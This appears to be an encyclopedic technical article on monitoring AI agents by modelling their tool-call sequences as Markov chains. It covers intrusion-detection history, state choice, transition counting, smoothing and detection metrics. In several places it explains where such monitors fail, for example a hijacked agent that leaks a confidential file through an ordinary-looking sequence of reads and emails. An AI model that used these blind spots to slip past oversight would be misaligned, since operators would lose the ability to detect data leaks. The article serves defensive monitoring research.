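# Markov-chain monitoring of AI agents' action sequences

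## What does it mean to model an agent's actions as a Markov chain?

Markov-chain monitoring is a method of supervising AI agents by the order of their actions. An agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task. Most of these actions are tool calls, which are requests to an outside function, such as searching a database, reading a file or sending an email. A Markov chain is a simple probability model of sequences in which the chance of each next step depends only on the current one. An operator fits a chain to the logs of past runs and compares new runs with it. The idea predates language models and comes from intrusion detection, the branch of computer security that looks for break-ins, where researchers modelled users' commands and programs' calls to the operating system.

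### The agent's loop and its log

An agent works in a loop. The language model outputs an action, the surrounding software executes it and returns the result, and the model outputs the next action with that result in its input. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that the company's coding agent can go through many rounds of model output and tool calls before a closing message returns control to the user. A session is one complete run of the agent on one task. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, write a session as (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T, o_T), where each a is an action and each o is the observation returned. Their sessions had 2 to 25 steps.

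A full log entry for one tool call contains the tool's name, the arguments (the inputs to the call), the response and the time, but many logs hold less. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, recommends logging the tool's name but makes the arguments and the response optional, because either may contain sensitive information. In one OpenTelemetry example, the tool's name is get_weather, the argument is the location Paris, and the response is "rainy, 57°F". A developer who keeps the defaults gets little more than a list of tool names with times, plus an error code where a call failed.

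The simplest Markov chain needs only that list. The drawback is that an email about lunch and an email containing a customer's password produce the same entry.

### Why the order of actions matters

Many safeguards check one action at a time. One rule may let an agent read a confidential file because its task requires it, and another may let it send email because that is part of its job. If the agent reads the file and then emails the contents to an outsider, it has leaked data without breaking either rule.

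In a longer example from Dhodapkar and Pishori, a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer records, reads the customers' emails, saves the data to a working file and sends a message that still contains the raw data. A monitor that checked each step separately would probably approve all four. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the same concern led the company to add monitoring of whole action sequences before it restored limited internal access to a long-running model, though nothing in the description suggests that this monitoring uses a Markov chain.

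### States, transitions and trajectories

The monitor gives every step a label from a fixed list so that it can count what happens in a session. This label is the step's state, and it can be as simple as the name of a tool. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) labelled steps in roughly this way and needed only 6 to 42 labels for each of twelve public collections of agent logs. Dhodapkar and Pishori instead used five risk levels, from SAFE to VIOLATED. A session's trajectory is its ordered sequence of actions. Once every action has a label, the monitor can treat the trajectory as a sequence of states x₁, x₂, …, xₙ.

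A first-order Markov chain makes one assumption about that sequence, the Markov property: given the current state, earlier states make no difference to the probability of the next one. In symbols,

P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, xₜ₋₁, …, x₁) = P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ).

The order of a chain is the number of preceding states that enter the calculation, so a second-order chain conditions on the last two.

A first-order chain therefore needs a probability p(i→j) for every pair of states, which is the probability that state j comes next when the current state is i. These probabilities form the transition matrix. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard definition of a Markov chain as a finite set of states and a matrix in which the probabilities out of each state sum to 1.

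Take an invented coding agent with two states, *edit* (it changes a file) and *test* (it runs the tests):

| Current state | Next is *edit* | Next is *test* |
|---|---|---|
| *edit* | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| *test* | 0.7 | 0.3 |

After an edit, this agent runs the tests four times out of five. The probability of a whole trajectory is the probability of its first state multiplied by the probability of every transition after it:

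P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × p(x₁→x₂) × … × p(xₙ₋₁→xₙ).

If every session opens with an edit, then P(x₁) = 1 and the trajectory *edit, test, edit, test* has probability 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.448. Four edits in a row have probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, which makes them 56 times less likely. These probabilities can be compared directly because both trajectories have four steps. Each extra step multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1, so a monitor has to correct for length before it compares a short session with a long one.

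The probabilities in a transition matrix are estimated by counting transitions in the agent's logs. In an example from Wang, Wei and colleagues, a household agent is in the kitchen with the stove off. Of the 184 transitions out of that state, 31 lead to the state in which the stove is on, so the estimated probability is 31/184, or about 17%. Operators usually also add a small count to transitions missing from the logs, a correction known as smoothing. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) reports a matrix from the logs of a working agent, with states for planning, exploring, executing and verifying. An executing step led to another executing step 68.0% of the time and to a verifying step only 2.1% of the time. An exploring step led to another exploring step 57.2% of the time.

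Modelling an agent's actions as a Markov chain means assuming that each action depends only on the one before it. For language-model agents, this is a simplification. Codex, for example, puts the conversation history into the prompt, so any earlier message or tool call can affect what comes next. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits Markov chains to agent logs to estimate reliability, treats the Markov property as an assumption to test against the logs. Its fitted chain summarises observed behaviour and is not claimed to recover the agent's hidden state.

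A careful choice of states can make up for part of the loss. Suppose an agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it. With tool names as states, a first-order chain contains the transitions read→write and write→email, both ordinary, but the dangerous combination of read and email never appears as a pair. Dhodapkar and Pishori build history into the state by deriving the risk level partly from the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far, a value that can rise during a session but never fall. When the email goes out, the current state still reflects the confidential file, however many steps ago the agent read it.

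### Learning what is normal

Anomaly detection means learning what normal behaviour looks like and flagging whatever departs from it. The operator collects sessions that seem normal and estimates a baseline transition matrix from them. The monitor then flags any new session that has a very low probability under this baseline. This requires no examples of attacks, which is useful because the operator may have seen few or no attacks on a given agent, and the next one may look different.

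The baseline has to be probabilistic because agents do not repeat themselves exactly. Language models choose their output partly at random, and *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) points out that the same model therefore produces different sequences of tools when it repeats a task. A monitor that flagged every new sequence would flag many harmless ones. The paper also argues that successful runs tend to converge on similar tools, even across different models, because a task can be completed in only a limited number of ways. This gives the baseline some regularity to capture, but it is weaker support for catching harm, since a run can differ greatly from the usual pattern, fail at its task and still do no damage.

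Anomaly detection assumes that harmful behaviour is rarer under the model than normal behaviour, but harmless behaviour can also be rare. In the matrix from *Your Agent Has a Genome*, the transition from executing a step to checking the work has a probability of 2.1%, although most operators would welcome it. Harmful behaviour can also be common. Dhodapkar and Pishori collected 100 sessions of research and communication tasks in a simulated environment, and their labelling rules counted all 100 as violations. A baseline fitted to those sessions would make leaking sensitive information look routine. The true number of leaks may be lower, because the labels depended on which tools and files the agent used, not on whether it had removed the sensitive parts before sending an email.

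### Scoring and prediction

An operator can use a Markov chain to score a trajectory so far or to predict its later steps. Scoring measures how unlikely the steps so far have been. Cho and colleagues, for example, average the improbability of the steps over the session, so long sessions don't look suspicious just because they are long. Prediction starts from the current state and computes the probability that the session will reach a bad state, often within a set number of steps.

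The matrix of Dhodapkar and Pishori shows how prediction works. From SAFE, an agent moves to the next level, MILD, with probability 0.32 and to ELEVATED with probability 0.14. Their training sessions contained no direct jump from SAFE to VIOLATED. But an agent in MILD moves to VIOLATED with probability 0.13, and an agent in ELEVATED does so with probability 0.07. The chance of going from SAFE to VIOLATED in two steps is the sum over both routes:

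0.32 × 0.13 + 0.14 × 0.07 ≈ 0.05.

The same arithmetic extends to any number of steps. VIOLATED is an absorbing state, one that the chain never leaves, because a sent email can't be unsent. Wang, Wei and colleagues compute the complementary probability, that the agent will stay safe, and their monitor intervenes when it falls below a threshold.

Anomaly scoring requires only sessions that the operator takes to be normal. For prediction, someone must define the bad state in advance, and the logs must contain enough sessions that reach or approach it to estimate the probabilities along the way. The advantage of prediction is that an alarm refers to a specific outcome. A high anomaly score shows only that a session is unusual, and a person then has to find out why. The two methods can also disagree about the same session. In the communication tasks above, an agent on its way to a leak was behaving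 typically for that kind of task, so it would look normal when scored against those sessions, even though prediction would rate its risk as high.

### How to measure a detector

Either kind of monitor ends up flagging some sessions and passing others, and the same measures apply to both. Dhodapkar and Pishori tested their predictive monitor on 72 sessions that they had kept out of the training data. Their published percentages correspond to these counts:

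| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating sessions | 36 | 2 | 38 |
| Safe sessions | 4 | 30 | 34 |

The **detection rate**, often called recall, is the share of bad sessions that the monitor flags, here 36 of 38, or 94.7%. The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless sessions that the monitor flags, here 4 of 34, or 11.8%. **Precision** is the share of flagged sessions that are bad, here 36 of 40, or 90%. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from 5% to 27%.

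Precision depends heavily on how common bad sessions are, and more than half of the sessions in this test were bad. High precision can therefore be misleading. For example, Cho and colleagues built a simple monitor to detect failing runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, and it reached a precision of 85.9%. But 84.3% of the runs in that dataset failed, so flagging every run would have given a precision of 84.3%.

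All of these figures also change with the alarm threshold. A more sensitive setting catches more bad sessions but also flags more harmless ones. **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two bad sessions score 5 and 3 and two harmless sessions score 4 and 1, the bad session scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that scores sessions at random has an AUROC of about 0.5.

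Cho and colleagues obtained values across most of this range when they tried to separate failed runs from successful ones. The share of a run's steps that were possible under their model gave an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance. They then trained a classifier on runs with known outcomes, using the improbability of the steps along with features such as message length and error rate. It reached 0.799 on SWE-agent and 0.941, its best result, on customer-service tasks for a telecoms company. In both cases, a "bad" run was one that failed at its task, whether or not it did harm.

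## How did the method work on system calls and user commands?

The early intrusion-detection studies used logs of system calls, such as a program's request to open a file, and logs of the commands that people type. The order of events worked well for detecting attacks on programs but less well for detecting impostors typing commands. AI agents share features with both programs and human users.

### Short sequences of system calls

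Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, monitored Unix programs that run with full privileges, where a successful attack does the most damage. They kept the name of each system call and ignored its arguments. Their baseline was a list of pairs of calls, which recorded the calls that had followed each call one place later, two places later and so on, up to the width of a window. They then took a new trace, which is the ordered list of calls from one run of a program, and counted the pairs that were not in the baseline.

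In Forrest and colleagues' worked example, the normal trace is *open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close*, and the list records which calls appear in the three positions after each call. If the fourth call is changed to *open*, 4 of the 18 pairs in the trace are not in the list, a mismatch rate of 22%. The list records only whether one call has ever followed another, so it resembles a transition matrix whose entries are either "seen" or "unseen". They suggested a Markov chain, which would also use the frequencies, as a possible extension.

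Forrest and colleagues wrote 112 test messages for sendmail, a program that delivers email, covering as many normal variations as possible. The messages produced over 1.5 million system calls, but with a window of six the list held only about 1,500 pairs. Almost no new pairs appeared after roughly the first 3,000 calls. They attribute this regularity to the fixed order of system calls in a program's code. A branch can change which stretch of code runs next, but the order within each stretch stays the same.

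Other common programs, checked against sendmail's list, had mismatch rates of about 5% to 32%. Attacks on sendmail itself were harder to detect. A script that added text to a protected file had a mismatch rate of 4.1%, an attack that overwrote part of the running program scored between 1.5% and 4.2%, and one that exploited an old mail alias scored 0.3%. A harmless fault, in which two accounts forwarded mail to each other in a loop, scored 1.8%. Any threshold low enough to catch the alias attack would also flag the loop.

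The experiment gives no false-positive rate, because the researchers kept adding pairs from normal messages until none of those messages produced a mismatch. They expected the method to miss an intruder who logs in with someone else's password, because the privileged programs would still run their normal code.

### What a hidden Markov model adds

Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter (1999), in *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls*, repeated the test on larger and more realistic logs. Their sendmail data came from a working mail server and contained 44.5 million calls, and one set of printing logs covered fifteen months. They compared four ways of modelling normal behaviour:

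- Sequence enumeration stores every run of six consecutive calls in the training data and counts any other run as a mismatch.
- A frequency version also counts a stored run as a mismatch if it makes up less than 0.001% of the training data.
- Rule induction learns rules that predict the last call in a run from the earlier ones, and counts violations of the most reliable rules.
- A hidden Markov model assigns probabilities to calls through a layer of states that the log does not show.

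In an ordinary Markov chain, the state is the label in the log. In a hidden Markov model, the program moves between hidden states according to one table of probabilities, and a second table gives the probability of each system call in each hidden state. Two *read* calls can then come from different hidden states, one that usually leads to a *write* and one that usually leads to a *close*. An ordinary first-order chain can't represent this difference, because it uses the same next-call probabilities after every *read*.

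This flexibility makes the model slow to train. Most of the programs used about 40 distinct calls, so Warrender and colleagues gave the model 40 hidden states, and it therefore had roughly 2 × 40² = 3,200 probabilities to estimate. Because the hidden states can't be observed, the training algorithm can't estimate these probabilities by counting transitions. It starts from initial guesses, usually random, and adjusts them over several passes to make the training traces more probable. Training took about two months on the largest data set, compared with a few hours for each of the other methods.

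At settings chosen to catch more than 95% of intrusions on average, the hidden Markov model and both versions of enumeration detected 96.9%, and rule induction detected 95.3%. When false alarms were also counted, the hidden Markov model had the best overall accuracy on average, but no method was best on every program. The comparison also favoured the hidden Markov model because it checked each call once, whereas one misplaced call can produce several mismatches in methods that check runs of six calls. Warrender and colleagues concluded that weaker methods are probably sufficient for this problem.

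None of the four methods was an ordinary Markov chain, but the frequency version of enumeration tested an assumption behind such a chain, that rare sequences are suspicious. It consistently performed worse than the other methods, partly because of long traces. A screen-locking program that ran for two days mostly repeated the same five calls, so every other normal sequence made up a tiny share of the data. A Markov chain partly avoids this problem because it calculates the probabilities out of each state separately, so a loop in one part of the program does not dilute the rest. The exit from a loop can still get a very low probability. If a program normally writes a thousand blocks before it closes a file, the step from *write* to *close* has a probability of about one in a thousand, even though every normal run contains it.

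False alarm rates varied more between programs than between methods, and sendmail and the fifteen-month printing logs had some of the highest. Warrender and colleagues measured the rates per decision rather than per session because some programs run for days. A typical trace has on the order of a thousand calls, so one false alarm per thousand decisions would flag roughly every trace.

### Detecting an impostor from typed commands

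Forrest and colleagues expected their method to miss intruders who used a stolen password. Detecting them requires a profile of the user instead of the program. For *Computer Intrusion* (2001), Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues collected 15,000 commands, without arguments, from each of about 70 Unix users. They chose 50 users as targets and inserted stretches of the other users' commands into the targets' logs. Each log had 150 blocks of 100 commands, and the first 50 blocks were left free of insertions for training. The researchers who tested the detectors did not know where the 40 inserted masquerades were.

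Ju and Vardi (1999), in *A Hybrid High-order Markov Chain Model for Computer Intrusion Detection*, wanted a chain that looked back over several commands, but the number of probabilities grows quickly with the order. With 500 different commands, a first-order chain has 500 × 499 = 249,500 free probabilities and a second-order chain has 124,750,000. A full tenth-order chain would have about 5 × 10²⁹. Ju and Vardi avoided this by using one transition table r for all ten preceding commands and giving each position a weight λ:

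P(next = c₀ | last ten = c₁, …, c₁₀) = λ₁r(c₀|c₁) + λ₂r(c₀|c₂) + … + λ₁₀r(c₀|c₁₀).

The weights sum to 1, so looking back ten commands adds only nine free parameters to the first-order table. However, each earlier command contributes separately, so the formula has no term for two commands that are ordinary alone but significant together.

Ju and Vardi reduced the table further by grouping each user's rarest commands under a single label. When these commands made up more than a fifth of a block, which happened about 8% of the time, the detector switched to a model that ignored order. It scored each block by comparing the block's probability under the target user's model with its highest probability under any other user's model. With profiles updated halfway through the test, the detector missed 77.1% of masquerade blocks at a false-alarm rate of 1% and 34.2% at a rate of 5%. False alarms often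 came in long runs, which they attributed to users who changed their habits and kept the new ones for a while.

Schonlau and colleagues compared this detector with five others. One of them, "uniqueness", ignores order and looks for commands that are new for the user and rare among everyone else. Its score for a block is

x = (1/n) Σₖ Wₖ(1 − Uₖ/U)nₖ,

where n is the number of commands in the block, nₖ is the number of times command k appears, and Uₖ of the U users have used that command before. The weight Wₖ is 1 if the command is new for this user. Otherwise it is negative, and it grows in size with the user's share of the command's total use. Suppose a block of 100 contains ten uses of a new command that only one of the 50 users has ever typed. These add 10 × 0.98/100 = 0.098 to the score. If 40 users had typed the command, they would add only 0.02.

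At the thresholds supplied with each method, the results were:

| Method | Information used | False alarms | Missed blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | New and rare commands, without order | 1.4% | 60.6% |
| One-step Markov | One preceding command | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Ju and Vardi's hybrid | Up to ten preceding commands | 3.2% | 50.7% |
| Compression | How well a block compresses after the user's past commands | 5.0% | 65.8% |
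| Sequence-match | Similarity to past runs of ten commands | 3.7% | 63.2% |
| IPAM | One preceding command | 2.7% | 58.9% |

These rows reflect different choices of threshold, so a fair comparison has to hold the false-alarm rate constant. At false-alarm rates between 1% and 5%, uniqueness clearly beat every method that used order. Below 0.5%, sequence-match and IPAM did best. Scores from Ju and Vardi's detector, which is built around a tenth-order Markov chain, had a correlation of 0.79 with uniqueness scores. Schonlau and colleagues attribute this to both methods' emphasis on rare commands, so much of the detector's success may have come from which commands appeared rather than their order.

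The order of commands did matter in one masquerade. An impostor repeated the sequence *sed*, *ln*, *sh* for several hundred commands. The account's owner had used all three commands before, but had never run *ln* right after *sed* or *sh* right after *ln*. The methods that used transitions gave the masquerade high scores, while the uniqueness and compression methods gave it low ones.

The miss rates were high partly because the test was hard. The impostors were ordinary users doing ordinary work, so the detectors had to tell one person from another without any sign of malicious intent. The data also allowed better detection than these six methods achieved. In *Masquerade Detection Using Truncated Command Lines*, Maxion and Townsend extended the experiments with a new classification algorithm and reported a 56% improvement in detection.

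### Order against frequency

A Markov chain also uses frequency, which makes the value of order difficult to isolate. If p(j) is the overall share of actions that are j, each transition probability splits into two factors:

p(i→j) = p(j) × [p(i→j)/p(j)].

The first factor is small when j is rare, whatever came before it. The second equals 1 when the current state i doesn't change the probability of j, and falls below 1 when j is less likely than usual after i. In the *sed*, *ln*, *sh* case, the second factor provided the evidence. A command that nobody in the training data had used would be suspicious because of the first factor alone.

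*Markov Chains, Classifiers, and Intrusion Detection* (Jha, Tan and Maxion, 2001) presented a general framework for building Markov-chain detectors and measures for evaluating them, and reported that its algorithm was effective in extensive experiments. Measuring how much the order of events contributes, though, requires testing the chain and a detector that ignores order on the same data.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2001), in *Probabilistic Techniques for Intrusion Detection Based on Computer Audit Data*, fitted a first-order Markov chain to 1,613 normal events from the security log of the Solaris operating system. They then used it to score the latest 15 events at each point in the test log. The chain performed slightly better than two statistical tests, chi-square and Hotelling's T², which used only the frequencies of recent event types, weighted to cover about the same span.

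Looking at several events at once made a much larger difference than using the chain instead of the frequency tests. In the same study, a decision tree given one event at a time caught 81.5% of attack events but flagged 60.9% of normal ones. A tree given recent frequencies caught 88.1% of attack events and flagged 4.6% of normal ones. Although the gap between the trees is far wider than the gap between the chain and the frequency tests, the trees' results are not directly comparable with the chain's because the trees trained on attacks as well as normal events.

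The data may have made detection easier than it would be in practice. The normal events came from a simulation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, while Ye and colleagues ran the attacks on a machine in their own laboratory. They considered the difference harmless because both machines ran the same version of the operating system. However, the normal training data contained only 11 of the 284 possible event types, so any other type would stand out, whether it came from an attack or from people using the machines differently. The attack data also contained no normal activity. Ye and colleagues warned that a first-order chain might perform poorly when attacks and normal activity are mixed, as they would be on a real system.

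*Host-Based Intrusion Detection Using Dynamic and Static Behavioral Models* (Yeung and Ding, 2003) found that hidden Markov models did better than frequency models on system calls but worse on typed commands. One likely reason is that a program's fixed code forces certain calls to follow others, while a person can often do the same work in several orders.

The amount of data per transition probably matters too. Warrender and colleagues trained on about 2.3 million sendmail calls, and their choice of 60 hidden states suggests about 60 distinct calls. A first-order chain over those calls has 60 × 59 = 3,540 free probabilities, or about 650 observations for each. In Schonlau's experiment, each user had only 5,000 training commands. Ju and Vardi's example of a chain over 500 commands has 249,500 free probabilities, which leaves about one observation for every 50. A frequency model of the same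 commands has 499 free probabilities, or about ten observations for each.

The two kinds of log also recorded different kinds of intrusion. Many attacks on a program force it to run code it would not normally run, which disturbs the order of its system calls. An impostor at a keyboard has different habits from the real user, which can show up in the choice of commands. Almost half of the distinct commands in Schonlau's training data were used by only one person.

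### From programs and people to agents

An agent's vocabulary is closer in size to a program's than to a user's. Cho and colleagues needed between 6 and 42 labels for their agent logs, about as many as the distinct system calls of a typical program in the 1999 tests. A first-order matrix of that size can be estimated from a moderate number of sessions. But each session provides much less evidence than a trace of system calls. The sessions that Dhodapkar and Pishori studied had at most 25 steps, while a trace often had around a thousand.

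An agent's action sequences fall somewhere between a program's and a person's in how regular they are. The software around the language model is fixed code, and some tools only make sense in a certain order, since an agent usually has to find a file before it can edit it. Within these constraints, the language model chooses each action according to the task. An agent that handles one narrow type of request may therefore be regular enough for a Markov chain to work well, while a general assistant's actions may vary as much as a person's.

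The success of frequency models on typed commands may not carry over to agents' tool calls. Uniqueness worked because people used different commands, but many copies of an agent share one short list of tools. If a misused agent can call only the tools it calls every day, a detector of new or rare tools will not flag the misuse.

A hijacked agent can also resemble the intruder with a stolen password. An attacker can persuade it to send the wrong file to the wrong person without causing an unusual sequence of tool calls. Warrender and colleagues came to believe that what to record matters more than which model to use. For an agent, deciding what to record includes deciding whether to log the arguments of tool calls as well as the tools' names.

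## How is a log of tool calls turned into a baseline?

An operator builds a baseline by assigning a state to every logged step and counting how often each state follows each of the others. The counting is easy to automate, but choosing the states takes more judgement because the monitor cannot distinguish two steps that share a state.

### Choosing the states

The usual starting point is to label each tool call with the tool's name. Cho and colleagues apply rules in a fixed order to each message in a log. If the message contains a tool call, the label is the tool's name. Otherwise they check for an action tag, then for a command inside a code block, and finally fall back on the sender's role and the type of content. Their labels therefore cover conversation as well as tool calls.

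Some tool names reveal more than others about what an agent did. In SWE-smith, one of Cho and colleagues' collections of coding sessions, the labels include *bash*, a tool that runs any command the agent types, so listing a folder and deleting it have the same state. For SWE-agent, they sorted the commands themselves into groups such as search, navigate, edit and execute. With message types added, this gave 24 labels, 17 of them rare.

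Labels can also be coarser than tool names. For an airline's customer-service agent, labels based on message roles reduced 17 activities to 5, with all the tools sharing one label. Cho and colleagues found that this made little difference when predicting which runs would fail. The AUROC differed by 0.05 or more between their default labels and the role-based ones only on datasets where the role-based scheme left three labels or fewer. But detecting leaks is a different task, because the monitor has to distinguish reading from emailing.

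A label can also reveal the outcome that a classifier is supposed to predict. In GUI-Odyssey, a collection of sessions on mobile phones, the last label is either COMPLETE or INCOMPLETE, so a classifier given these labels reached a perfect AUROC of 1. Cho and colleagues therefore left the dataset out of their failure tests.

An operator can group similar steps automatically instead of writing rules to label them. TraceToChain, the pipeline presented in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, first describes each step with a list of numbers, which can encode the type of tool, whether the step is a retry, and any error code. It then uses Ward clustering, which starts with every step in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the spread within groups.

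The pipeline chooses the number of groups with the silhouette score. For a single step, the score is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the step's average distance to the other steps in its group and b is its average distance to the steps in the nearest other group. An average close to 1 means that the groups are compact and far apart. TraceToChain tries every number of groups in a set range and keeps the one with the highest average.

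Clustering can separate a first attempt from a retry even when both use the same tool. It can also put different tools into one state if their features are similar. The states in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* include *plan*, *retry*, *wait* and *tool_call*. A single state for tool calls may be enough to estimate how reliably an agent finishes its tasks, but it would hide the difference between opening a file and sending it to someone.

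The evidence for the clustering comes from 400 simulated sessions for each of seven imitation agents. The researchers fitted a chain to half of each agent's sessions and tested it on the other half. The fitted chains had five or six states, and their predictions of the share of sessions that would have succeeded by a given step were off by at most 0.053. However, the simulated steps came from distinct states with a little noise added, so the groups were easy to find. Real steps may not form clear groups, and the silhouette score would still select a number of groups.

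A third approach keeps the tool's name and adds a class for its arguments. Maggi, Matteucci and Zanero did this for Unix programs in *Detecting Intrusions through System Call Sequence and Argument Analysis*. In their data, *open* made up 86% to 96% of each program's recorded calls, so most transitions in a chain built on names alone would have been from *open* to *open*. They split the call into states such as *open1*, *open2* and *open3* according to which file the program opened and how.

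They formed these classes by measuring the distance between arguments. For file paths, the distance depends on how deep each file lies in the directory tree. In their example, the system library /usr/lib/libc.so and the password file /etc/passwd differ by one level, so the distance between them is 6, a fixed 5 for differing in depth plus 1 for the level. Two libraries in the same folder have a distance of 0. The rule is crude, since it would also give a distance of 0 to /etc/passwd and a harmless file such as /tmp/notes.

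One attack in their tests shows how splitting calls by argument class can reveal an abnormal transition. The attack targeted fdformat, a program that formats floppy disks, and caused it to open a language file with an unusual name. This was a step from *open2* to *open10*, which had never occurred in training, but with only call names as states it would have been another *open* after an *open*. The call that launched the attack, however, had a transition probability of 1, and only its overlong argument was abnormal.

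These results need some caution because the test data were simple. The log contained only five normal runs of fdformat, so almost any variation would have been new. Maggi and colleagues found that a short script flagging any argument longer than 500 characters could catch every attack of this type in the data with no false alarms.

For an AI agent, the options compare as follows:

| State | Steps that share a state | Steps that get different states |
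|---|---|---|
| Message role | All tool calls | A tool call and a reply to the user |
| Tool name | An email to a colleague and an email to an outsider | Reading a file and sending an email |
| Cluster of step features | Steps with similar features, even from different tools | A first attempt and a retry, if the features record retries |
| Tool name and argument class | Emails to two different outsiders | An email to a colleague and an email to an outsider |

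States can also describe the agent's situation instead of its latest action, as the risk levels used by Dhodapkar and Pishori do. States of this kind are better suited to prediction.

Finer states preserve more of what happened, but each one then has fewer observations. Cho and colleagues found a severe case of this with RPNI, an older algorithm that normally learns from both permitted and forbidden sequences. Given only real SWE-agent sessions, it had produced 59,510 states when it reached its time limit. They measured prediction error as the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability a model assigned to the actual next step. RPNI's error was 4.28 bits per step, compared with 4.58 for guessing evenly among the 24 labels, 2.85 for using only the labels' overall frequencies, and 1.07 for a model with one state per label.

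### Counting the transitions

Take an invented support agent with four tools: *search* finds a customer's file, *read* opens it, *write* drafts a reply and *email* sends the reply. The operator uses the tool names as states, adds a start and an end, and counts the transitions in 200 sessions:

| Current state | search | read | write | email | end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 180 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
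| search | 60 | 180 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 260 |
| read | 20 | 40 | 140 | 0 | 40 | 240 |
| write | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 40 | 150 |
| email | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The agent read a file 240 times and started a draft immediately afterwards 140 times, so the simplest estimate of p(read→write) is 140/240, or 58%. As a check on the counting, the *read* column also adds up to 240, and the end column adds up to 200, one for each session.

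The table has 25 cells to fill from 950 transitions. If the operator split *read* into ordinary and confidential files and *email* into internal and external recipients, the table would have 49 cells to fill from the same 950 transitions.

If a session was still running when the operator copied the log, its last recorded step is not where it ended, so *Measuring the Unmeasurable* counts its transitions but does not add one to an end state. The paper also splits the end state into success and failure, which would give the support agent six possible next states instead of five.

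Cho and colleagues build the same kind of table in more steps. They start with a prefix tree, which has a separate node for every distinct opening sequence. In the session *user, search, edit, search, execute*, the two searches occupy separate nodes because different steps precede them. They then merge all nodes reached by the same label, so the two searches become one state and the path from search to edit and back becomes a loop. The result is a finite-state machine, a set of states and the permitted transitions between them. It has one state per label and one for the start. Finally, they delete any transition that occurred only once in the log, unless it is the only way out of its state.

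Each state in this machine records only the latest label, so adding transition probabilities makes it a first-order Markov chain. Cho and colleagues checked this on all twelve datasets and found that the machine's prediction error was within 0.0009 bits per step of the error of a first-order chain with a start state.

Even without probabilities, the machine's list of permitted transitions can serve as a baseline, much like the list of call pairs that Forrest and colleagues kept for Unix programs. When Cho and colleagues shuffled the steps of real sessions from eight datasets, the list rejected at least 99.9% of the shuffled sessions. A harmful session is unlikely to be as disordered as a shuffled one, so this figure is better evidence of how regular the agents are than of how many attacks the list would catch.

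### Transitions missing from the log

The support agent never sent an email straight after reading a file, so simple counting gives p(read→email) = 0/240 = 0. Any session with that step would also have probability zero, however ordinary its other steps were. The monitor could not rank such sessions against each other, and one harmless new step would lower a session's probability more than any number of very rare steps.

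Zeros cause the opposite problem in prediction. Wang, Wei and colleagues point out that gaps in the data can make a reachable state look unreachable. If the missing transition is the one that leads to harm, the monitor will calculate a risk of zero.

A transition's absence from the log does not show that its probability is zero. If 1% of reads were followed directly by an email, 240 independent reads would still have about a 9% chance of including no such transition. Maggi and colleagues left unseen transitions at zero, so any new transition counted as an anomaly. This choice is easier to defend for a program whose code fixes the order of its calls than for an agent whose language model chooses its calls partly at random.

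Smoothing avoids zeros by adding a small number a to every count:

p(i→j) = (c_ij + a) / (c_i + a·m).

Here c_ij is the number of transitions from state i to state j, c_i is the total number of transitions out of state i, and m is the number of possible next states. The term a·m in the denominator keeps the probabilities in each row adding up to 1. The support agent has five possible next states, so with a = 1, known as add-one or Laplace smoothing, the probability of an email straight after a read is

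(0 + 1) / (240 + 5) = 1/245 ≈ 0.4%.

The full transition matrix is:

| Current state | search | read | write | email | end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.883 | 0.102 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| search | 0.230 | 0.683 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.079 |
| read | 0.086 | 0.167 | 0.576 | 0.004 | 0.167 |
| write | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.071 | 0.652 | 0.265 |
| email | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.962 |

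Smoothing barely changes the probabilities of common transitions. The probability of *read* to *write*, for example, falls from 58.3% to 57.6%. The probability of an unseen transition, however, depends entirely on a and the size of the row. With a = 0.1, the probability of *read* to *email* would be about 0.04%, a tenth of its current value. Because the log contains 100 emails and 240 reads, the matrix makes a search after an email more than twice as likely as an email after a read, although neither appears in the log.

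The effect is stronger when there are many labels and little data. Cho and colleagues' largest label set, for a telecoms company's agent, has 42 labels. If a state with 42 possible successors appears ten times in the log, add-one smoothing adds 42 invented observations to the ten real ones, so about 80% of the counts in that state's row come from the smoothing.

Wang, Wei and colleagues limit the problem by smoothing only the transitions that can occur. Their formula replaces m with kᵢ, the number of valid next states after state i, and gives all other transitions a probability of zero. In their driving example, a car that has crashed cannot reach its destination. If the support agent's software refused to send an email unless the previous step was a draft, *read* would have four valid next states, *read* to *email* would have probability zero, and *read* to *write* would have probability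 141/244.

This works only if "valid" means that the software allows a step, even if company policy forbids it. If an operator rules out the step from *read* to *email* because of policy, but the software still allows it, the monitor would always assign a probability of zero to the very step the operator wants to catch.

A smoothed probability is also only an estimate, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* shows how to put a range around it. Add-one smoothing gives the same answer as a Bayesian calculation that begins with every possible row of probabilities equally likely and then updates on the counts. The updated distribution over the whole row is a Dirichlet distribution. For a single transition it reduces to a Beta distribution with parameters

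c_ij + a and c_i + a·m − c_ij − a.

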